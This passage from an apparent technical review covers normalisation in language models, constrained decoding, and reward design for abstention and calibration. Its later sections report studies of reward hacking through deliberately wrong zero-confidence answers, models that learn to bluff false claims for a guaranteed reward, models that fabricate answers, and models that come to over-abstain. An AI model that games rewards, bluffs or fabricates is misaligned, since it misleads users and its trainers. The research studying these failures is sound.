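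|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 and −2 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 73% | 20% |
| B | 0 | 1 and −2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 27% | 80% |

A local model that used only the immediate scores would have label bias. After A, its softmax would give each continuation 50%, however bad both are. Each reply starting with A would then have a 37% probability, ahead of the best reply starting with B at 26%. The global model gives the same B reply a probability of 76%. Using $q$ as the logit also gives 76%, with an ordinary softmax at each step.

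Subtracting $V$ recovers the immediate scores, so the mapping is one-to-one. Training on text doesn't require calculating $V$ directly, which would mean working backwards from every possible ending. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable log-likelihood loss is the same for local and global models, and that a local model that reaches it has the right $V$ in its logits. They checked this on models small enough for them to calculate the partition function exactly. The local model was a transformer that read only earlier tokens, and the global model was a transformer that read in both directions. Both reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

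A real network only approximates the right logits $q^*$. For replies of at most $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the two models satisfies

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{global}},\, p_{\text{local}}) \;\le\; 2T \max |q^* - q|$$

If no logit is wrong by more than 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.2 for a ten-token reply and at most 10 for a 500-token reply. At a divergence of 10, the local model would make typical replies about 22,000 times less probable than it should, so the bound is weak for long replies.

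Blondel and colleagues also acknowledge that the equivalence treats the scores as a table with a free entry for every possible context and ignores errors in training. They note that a local network must both score the current token and estimate the value of all possible futures using only the text so far, whereas an energy network can use the finished reply. They leave open how much harder the local network's task is.

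### "Alice likes tea"

The monograph *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* uses a small example to support its claim about label bias in unconditional models. The training data are "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea", the last of which contains a mistake. A local bigram model gives every unseen word pair the same small probability $\varepsilon$, so it gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, 0.33$\varepsilon$. A global model using the same word pairs gives these sentences log-probabilities of −7.06 and −7.79, which makes the correct sentence about twice as probable.

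This tie arises because every unseen pair gets the same $\varepsilon$, which local normalisation does not require. A local bigram model could match the global one by giving "likes" a probability of about 0.0026 after "Alice", and "like" about 0.0012 after "Tom". If unseen pairs instead got probabilities in proportion to how often the second word occurs, the local model would also make "Alice likes tea" twice as probable. The example therefore shows a difference in how the two models generalise from very little data, not in what they can represent. According to the monograph, the harm depends on the data and the model.

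The monograph's stronger case is live speech recognition, where the system has to output each word shortly after someone says it, so it makes decisions before it has the whole input. The monograph cites a 2022 study by Variani and colleagues in which switching to global normalisation significantly improved the accuracy of these systems.

### Answers that are easy to check but hard to find

The equivalence between local and global models does not account for the computation needed to produce the logits. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that this computation can be prohibitive. Their proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" followed by 1, 1, 0, 1 for A to D. A global model can score such a text quickly by checking the values and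 giving the text a score of zero if they make the formula false.

A local model given only the formula must determine whether the first value can be 1 (true). For any formula F, the new formula "X is false, or F is true", with X as its first variable, always has a solution because X can be false. But it has a solution with X true only if F has a solution. A fast and exact next-token predictor could therefore tell whether any given formula has a solution, which is a hard problem.

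The theorem relies on the unproven but widely believed assumption that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, even with a stored table of polynomial size, such as a network's weights. Under this assumption, either the running time or the number of parameters must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More training data would not help, and even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard. Blondel and colleagues show that the right logits exist. For some distributions, however, no network of practical size can compute them for long texts.

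Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model. The last column concerns texts whose validity is easy to check.

| Model | Compact parameters | Fast scoring | Fast sampling | Can give probability to exactly the valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autoregressive with hidden intermediate text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
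| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third kind writes some working before its answer, and only the answer counts as output. The working has to come first because hidden text after the answer adds no expressive power. Models that reason before they reply have this form, so a model can avoid the limit and still use local normalisation. Blondel and colleagues also suggest studying how such reasoning increases what autoregressive models can express.

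This theorem shows a limit on what local models can represent with bounded computation. It matters for puzzles and proofs, where the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. Recalling Kalai's birthday takes no search, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model invents one.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing advocate of energy-based models, made a different argument in 2022. As Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models*, sets it out, each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the reply off the correct path, independently of the others, and the model can never recover. A reply of $T$ tokens is then entirely correct with probability

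$$(1-\varepsilon)^{T}$$

A 200-token reply is correct 13% of the time if the error rate is 1% per token, and 98% of the time if it is 0.01%.

The algebra is right, but Miranda questions the assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. The last assumption is false for a system that checks its work and backtracks. Miranda hypothesizes that the leading laboratories have used more data, computation and post-training to lower $\varepsilon$ until models can handle the lengths users need. In 2022 a person had to supervise almost every step a model took, but by 2026 tasks with many steps had become routine.

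Miranda also points out that accumulating errors and the computation needed for the partition function are separate issues. The formula doesn't specify how a model normalises its scores. A local model with the right logits has no errors to accumulate, and a badly trained energy function can score a wrong reply above a right one. Many fabrications also occur without accumulated errors, since a model can get a birthday wrong from the first token.

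### A shortcut in training

LeCun assumes that training produces a good next-token predictor and that small errors then add up. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) tested whether training does produce a good predictor. Their task uses a graph in which several separate paths lead away from a central node. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them.

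The hard part is choosing the first node, because only one path leads to the goal. Working backwards makes this easy, since every node has a single predecessor. But teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by looking up the edge out of the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, only the loss on the first node still trains it to find the whole path. That signal is all-or-nothing, because one wrong step in the backward search usually gives the wrong first node.

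The researchers trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did about as well as guessing, which gives 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its path to the end nearly every time, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult. This confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut.

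Training on the reversed path, from goal to start, greatly improved accuracy, even in models trained from scratch. Another version hid the correct path during training, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not even fit the training data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) examines the same task and studies objectives that don't depend on a fixed left-to-right order.

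Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach. The losses are consistent with this. With five paths, a model that guesses the first node has an expected loss of at least log 5, or 1.61, on that token, while a model that solves the task has a loss of zero. The token-level loss therefore favours the right solution, but training fails to find it, which is as bad for a developer as a flawed objective.

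Training can encourage planning while keeping local normalisation. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) make the network compute several internal states before it outputs certain tokens. They train each state to predict a token further ahead, and the model then chooses the next token with an ordinary softmax. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of standard training and of a version that adds "pause" tokens but doesn't train the model to look ahead.

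| Task | Standard training | Pause tokens | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA, a reasoning test | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the larger Sudoku, extra tokens alone made no difference, so the gain came from training the model to look ahead. Like the path-finding task, these puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so they test planning rather than factual knowledge.

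### Label bias in constrained decoding

A clear form of label bias remains when developers force a model to follow a format, such as the grammar of a programming language or a form with fixed fields. In constrained decoding, a parser finds the tokens that cannot lead to a valid output. The decoder sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Every output is valid, but rescaling at each step discards information about how much probability the model assigned to invalid tokens.

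Suppose a model chooses A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Only 1% of its continuations after A fit the format, compared with 90% after B. Both tokens can lead to valid outputs, so masking leaves A at 90%. But without constraints, the model would produce a valid output starting with A with probability 0.009, and one starting with B with probability 0.09. A should therefore start 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of valid outputs.

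The format acts like a later word in the tagging example. It counts against A, but the model's probability for A does not reflect it. A language model that processes its whole prompt can still have label bias here, because the decoder enforces a condition that is not included when the model calculates its probabilities.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact correction. Let $c(y_{\le t})$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from $y_{\le t}$, would produce a valid output. The correct next-token probability is

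$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t}, v)}$$

Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable. One example is a format that allows the string 00000 and any string of five binary digits that starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the simplest case, a model that considers all 17 allowed strings equally likely. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17, because 0 and 1 are equally likely at the first step and 0 leaves only one valid ending.

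Park and colleagues also asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. When masking restricted the output to a set format, only 30% did. The format allows many strings ending in 1, but the decoder often started with 0, and the only allowed string that starts with 0 is 00000.

### Repairing the distribution

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. In the example with A and B, 9.9% of outputs are valid, so it takes about ten attempts to get one. With a strict format or a long output, it can take too many attempts to be practical.

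No method is fast in every case. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are efficient autoregressive models and easily checked constraints for which no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the valid outputs. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the related point that exact conditioning on a property of the whole text can be hard even when next-token probabilities are easy to calculate. Practical methods therefore approximate $c$ or correct for it.

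Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the same assumption as masking, that $c$ is 1 wherever a valid ending exists. After each sample, it works backwards through the tokens and replaces these values with more accurate ones. In their illustration, the model gives each further 0 a probability of 0.45 and gives stopping after 00000 a probability of $10^{-8}$. Once ASAp has sampled 00000, its estimate of $c$ for an initial 0 falls from 1 to about $4 \times 10^{-10}$, and it almost never starts with 0 again. The estimates are never too low, and they approach the true values as the number of samples grows. In tests on program synthesis and sentence parsing, ASAp often produced outputs to which the model assigned higher probability than those from masking. However, ASAp does no better than masking if it draws only one sample.

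Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial outputs in parallel. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to apply constraints on both form and meaning. Suppose that 90 of 100 partial outputs start with A and 10 with B, and that the parser can recognise invalid continuations at the next token. Masking then keeps 1% of the probability after A and 90% after B. Sequential Monte Carlo weights each output by the share kept, so the weights total 0.9 for A and 9 for B. Drawing a new set of 100 in proportion to these weights leaves about nine that start with A, which is the correct share.

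The correction can come too late if a constraint rules out bad outputs only near the end, because a small set of candidates may no longer include any good ones. Loula and colleagues found that their performance gains came from approximating the correct conditional distribution more closely, which suggests that the bias from masking hurts performance in practice.

A third approach, described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), uses Markov-chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a complete valid output and repeatedly rewrites it from some point onwards. *TreeCoder* (Princis and colleagues, 2025) compares the three approaches. All of them converge to the correct distribution, but sequential Monte Carlo needs more memory, while the other two can stop whenever time runs out. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise between speed and accuracy. After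 an invalid token, masking goes back one step and ASAp goes back to the beginning, while approximately aligned decoding goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain.

Training can also adapt the model to the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a score for the complete output. A frozen copy of the model computes this score from how probable the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training improved constrained greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sampling methods, including sequential Monte Carlo, that generated ten times as much text. The trained model still normalises at every step, so the sequence-level reward partly offsets the harm from local masking.

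### Forced formats and fabrication

Restricting a model's output format can prevent some fabrications. Models that write code sometimes call methods that don't exist, and a decoder with a list of the real ones can block the invented names. The model can still call a real method that is wrong for the task.

A format can also cause fabrication by not allowing abstention. In the earlier birthday example, the model gave a fabricated date a probability of 0.6, the true date 0.1 and "not sure" 0.3. If a form accepts only dates, the fabrication rate rises from 60% to 86%. Grammar-aligned decoding gives the same result, because 86% is the correct probability once "not sure" is excluded. The form is badly designed, and letting it accept "unknown" would solve this problem.

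Even with that option, the model's wording can determine whether masking produces more or fewer fabrications than the correct conditional distribution. Suppose the form accepts "unknown" or a date in numbers, such as 03-07. The model writes "unknown" 40% of the time and starts with a number the other 60%. After a number, it usually continues with a month in words, as in "3 July", so only 5% of these answers fit the form. Masking produces a date 60% of the time, whereas the correct conditional distribution produces one only 7% of the time. If the model had no basis for any date, masking would cause far more fabrications. But if the model wrote its dates in the accepted format and usually broke the format by adding an explanation after "unknown", the correct distribution would contain more fabricated dates than masking produces.

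## Rewarding correct answers and abstention, 2025 and 2026

A form that accepts "unknown" helps only if writing it can bring a higher expected reward than guessing. The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, like the accuracy scores that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A random guess at a birthday has an expected reward of 1/365 and abstaining has 0, so guessing is better however small the chance of being right.

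### The break-even probability

Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, abstaining earns 0, and a correct answer still earns 1. If the model's answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

This is positive only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the model has a 30% chance of being right and $\lambda = 1$, answering has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better by abstaining. Answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

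| Penalty $\lambda$ | Break-even probability | Expected reward at a 30% chance | Expected reward at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80% | −2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 91% | −6.70 | −1.20 |

A developer who wants answers only above a probability $p$ can set $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should reject an input. The same choice arose in the cheque readers of the 1990s, which could return either a doubtful reading or none.

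### One training method, two rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training method fixed and changes only the reward, which separates the effect of what is scored from the effect of the objective's form. Both rewards give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for "I don't know", while the three-valued reward gives 0. The binary reward creates the same incentive to guess as a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, because a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

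They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. They counted every wrong answer as a fabrication, as most tests do. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of wrong answers followed by the percentage of correct ones, averaged over the four sets. The rest are abstentions.

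| Model | Prompted only | Supervised fine-tuning | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no retrieval | 53.1 / 32.1 | 75.2 / 24.8 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
| Qwen, no retrieval | 61.4 / 22.7 | 78.7 / 21.3 | 70.6 / 28.6 | 12.9 / 18.6 |
| Llama, retrieval | 54.1 / 37.7 | 58.9 / 41.1 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 44.4 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 46.5 / 38.6 | 59.1 / 40.9 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 14.6 / 37.6 |

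Without retrieval, the binary and three-valued rewards had opposite effects on fabrication in Llama, although both are sequence-level scores. Before training, Llama abstained on 14.8% of questions. After training with the binary reward, it answered all of them, which raised correct answers by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2 points. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 32.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

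With retrieval, the binary reward again eliminated abstention, but it lowered Llama's fabrication rate from 54.1% to 47.7%. The documents contained many of the answers, and training taught the model to find more of them, so its accuracy rose by 14.5 points, more than the 8.2 points by which its abstention rate fell. Qwen's fabrication rate rose because its accuracy increased by only 9.3 points while its abstention rate fell by nearly 13. A reward for correctness alone can therefore reduce fabrication when the model has evidence it can learn to use. In both models, the three-valued reward still resulted in less than half as many wrong answers as the binary reward.

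### How the group average produces the difference

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of REINFORCE that compares each reply with a group of replies to the same question. The number that multiplies the gradient is called the advantage, and for a reply with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a group contains one fabrication and one "I don't know", the binary reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the fabrication −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows the calculation for a group of eight replies.

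| Reply | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | 2.65 | +1 | 1.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

The binary reward discourages abstentions and fabrications equally. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining becomes more likely here because the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, which makes the average reward negative. If correct answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be positive and abstaining would become less likely. The sign of the group average is therefore an estimate, based on samples, of whether the model's chance of success is above the 50% that $\lambda = 1$ requires.

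On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, Llama trained with supervised fine-tuning or the binary reward fabricated an answer almost every time. When trained with the three-valued reward, it fabricated on 15.5% of these questions and abstained on 84.5%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. When that reward is $a$ instead of 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the probability of being correct is above $(1+a)/2$. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieval.

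| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Abstention rises with the break-even probability, as the rule predicts. They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best "truthfulness" score, but that score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also the average three-valued reward. A hospital more concerned about errors than missing answers might reasonably prefer the setting in the last row.

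### Abstention through a token-level loss

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers did worst in the main comparison. It uses the ordinary token-level loss, and every training example contains an answer, even when the model cannot answer the question. The model learns to supply a date whether or not it has any basis for one.

The same loss can also be used to train a model to abstain. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the answer in the training data with "I don't know". Without retrieval, fine-tuning on this data lowered Qwen's fabrication rate from 61.4% to 11.3%, slightly below the 12.9% it reached with the three-valued reward. But Qwen answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, compared with 18.6% with the reward. Llama, fine-tuned on the relabelled data, answered 33.5% of questions wrongly and 19.9%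 correctly, both worse than with reinforcement learning.

So a large reduction in fabrication didn't require a sequence-level objective, but reinforcement learning made the model better at choosing when to abstain. The difference was clearest on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that neither method used in training. Llama abstained on 91.3% of them after fine-tuning on relabelled data, but on only 2.7% after training with the three-valued reward. Training with that reward also raised its accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

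One likely reason is that the relabelled data records what the model knew before training. Wei and colleagues added the same labels to the three-valued reward, giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times. This brought no improvement, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A model could also answer every question and say how likely each answer is to be right. Ordinary wording is a poor guide to that likelihood. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in *Wrong with Confidence* and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think".

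Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to follow each answer with a number between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness. The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer, $a = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

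$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. They prove that this reward favours accuracy and calibration together. If the answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \big[q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2\big] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is $c = q$, because that makes the second term zero. The expected reward is then $q^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.09 when the model states 30% confidence and −0.27 when it states 90%.

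The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get a perfect score, a form of reward hacking that Damani and colleagues warn about in earlier methods. Adding the correctness term removes this temptation for the Brier score but not for log loss, the penalty behind ordinary likelihood training. With log loss, a model that states its true probability expects

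$$q + q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is −0.19, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberate error is the better choice whenever the best honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but doesn't eliminate it, because the log terms become infinitely steep as $q$ approaches zero. The theorem therefore needs a bounded scoring rule, for which a large enough weight on correctness always removes the advantage of deliberate errors.

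To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other test sets.

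| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved calibration on HotpotQA, mostly because accuracy rose toward the model's stated confidence, which was already too high. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. RLCR improved calibration in both settings, but its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, since it means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

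Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model writes before stating its confidence. When the model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model can be well calibrated without showing users which answers to doubt. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer, for example, would have almost no calibration error. A separate measure gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. RLCR reached 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for the correctness reward, so its confidence is informative, but many wrong answers still have confidence as high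 as correct ones. RLCR also still gives a specific answer to every question. To make it abstain when its confidence is low, someone has to choose a threshold, which is the same as choosing $\lambda$.

### Training a separate model for each penalty

The simplest way to set $\lambda$ would be to state it in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain for 0. On arithmetic, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right scores −9.1 on average, while a model that always abstains scores 0.

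Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, trains on the three-valued reward of +1, 0 and $-\lambda$, where the penalty $\lambda$ is adjustable. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for each penalty, using the harder levels of MATH. The figures for correct answers at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 10$ follow from the other published results.

| Penalty | Correct | Wrong | Correct among answers given |
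|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Moving from no penalty to $\lambda = 1$ removed five errors for every correct answer lost. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for every error removed, which is worthwhile only if a user considers an error at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good. With $\lambda = 10$, the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

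Mohamadi and colleagues also chained these models. Each problem goes first to the model trained with $\lambda = 10$, and whenever a model abstains, the problem passes to the next, in the order 5, 2, 1 and 0. The chain solved 90.0% of the MATH problems using an average of 1.58 queries, while a majority vote over 16 samples solved 91.1%. But the last model answers almost everything, so the share of wrong answers rose to 10.0%. Without that last model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong.

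The Reinforced Hesitation models were also compared with a model trained in the style of RLCR, which abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below the break-even probability. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every nonzero penalty, especially the high ones.

Training a single model for all the penalties was much less successful. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty $\lambda$ at random for each problem and stated it in the prompt. The abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. They proposed that the optimisation treats the changing penalty partly as noise and settles on behaviour suited to the average penalty.

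### A confidence target in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced much of this difficulty to the formula for the advantage. The user states a target accuracy $\tau$, and the penalty in training is $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which makes $\tau$ the break-even probability. An earlier method used the same reward with GRPO, but the model's behaviour hardly changed with the target.

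The reason is that the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. If half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 with a target of 0.5, and −9 and 0 with a target of 0.9.

| Target | Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.9 | −9 and 0 | −4.5 and +4.5 | −1 and +1 |

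The last column is the same for both targets, so the size of the penalty has no effect on the update. This happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. A group with only one kind gives no update. The penalty's size affects the update only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare from the start of training and became rarer.

He and colleagues subtract the mean and leave out the division. A few questions with high targets can then dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. They therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-\tau)^b$. The factor is positive and applies equally to every reply in the group, so the break-even probability stays at $\tau$. They raise $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Starting at 0 keeps the signal strong while the model learns to tell the targets apart,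 and ending at 1 keeps later updates stable.

They tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers fell from roughly a quarter of all questions to a tenth. One model can therefore adjust to different targets, contrary to what the earlier failures had suggested, but it isn't guaranteed to meet them. A user who asked for 90% accuracy got 81% on average.

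### When abstention takes over

The break-even rule assumes that the chance of success is fixed and that each question is separate, but during training the model improves, and an update on one question changes its behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov studied both effects. In one experiment they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so by the rule, the expected reward for answering should fall below that for abstaining once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

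| Penalty, relative to 2.34 | Success rate needed | Held-out problems answered after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 65% | 97% |
| 1.25 times | 75% | 94% |
| 4 times | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

The third row, which comes from a single run, contradicts the simple prediction. At 1.25 times the threshold, a model with a 70.1% success rate does worse on average by answering than by abstaining, yet it answered 94% of the problems. Its success rate on training problems passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on it did better by answering. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs with the mildest penalty, where the model almost never abstained, so skipping hard problems does not fully explain the rise.

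At four times the threshold, the model's accuracy also improved, but it reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. GRPO cannot reinforce a reply that the model no longer samples, so further training could not bring the answers back. The model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A rule applied to each question separately would have kept many of those answers, but training the model to abstain on hard problems also made it abstain on easy ones.

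Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving answers and the safe reply that crowds them out. This could explain two results from Mohamadi and colleagues, who also trained a small model on logic puzzles. With $\lambda = 10$, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With $\lambda = 20$, the model eventually abstained on everything.

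Training can also favour a false claim over an honest one. In Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments, a model had to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. It received a fixed reward of 0.6 for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. The opposite verdict earned a reward only if a checker accepted the model's list of everything that does follow. When the conclusion did not follow, the model could therefore make a false claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt an honest answer that might earn nothing.

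A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as the checker gave at the start of training. The comparison used nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing initially earned slightly or clearly more reward than honesty. Five of the nine runs with the checker ended mostly honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. Unlike the lottery, the checker gives more reward as the model's attempts improve.

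The reward changed what the collapsed models asserted, but their internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of case. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's activations before training still ranked the cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time in models trained on the easier version of the task.

This suggests starting with a reward that clearly rewards honest attempts, then making it stricter once the model has improved. On the harder version of the task, models trained in this order ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained with the strict reward from the start. For abstention, the equivalent would be starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it, which Bottman and Oblomkov did not test. Their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters.

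### Guessing by deployed models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their rewards, but outsiders can measure how often the finished models guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced AA-Omniscience to do this. The test now has 3,000 factual questions in economically important fields. Its main index gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the three-valued reward with $\lambda = 1$. When the test came out, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

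The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, among those it does not get right. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and never abstains has a rate of 100%, and one that always abstains has a rate of 0%.

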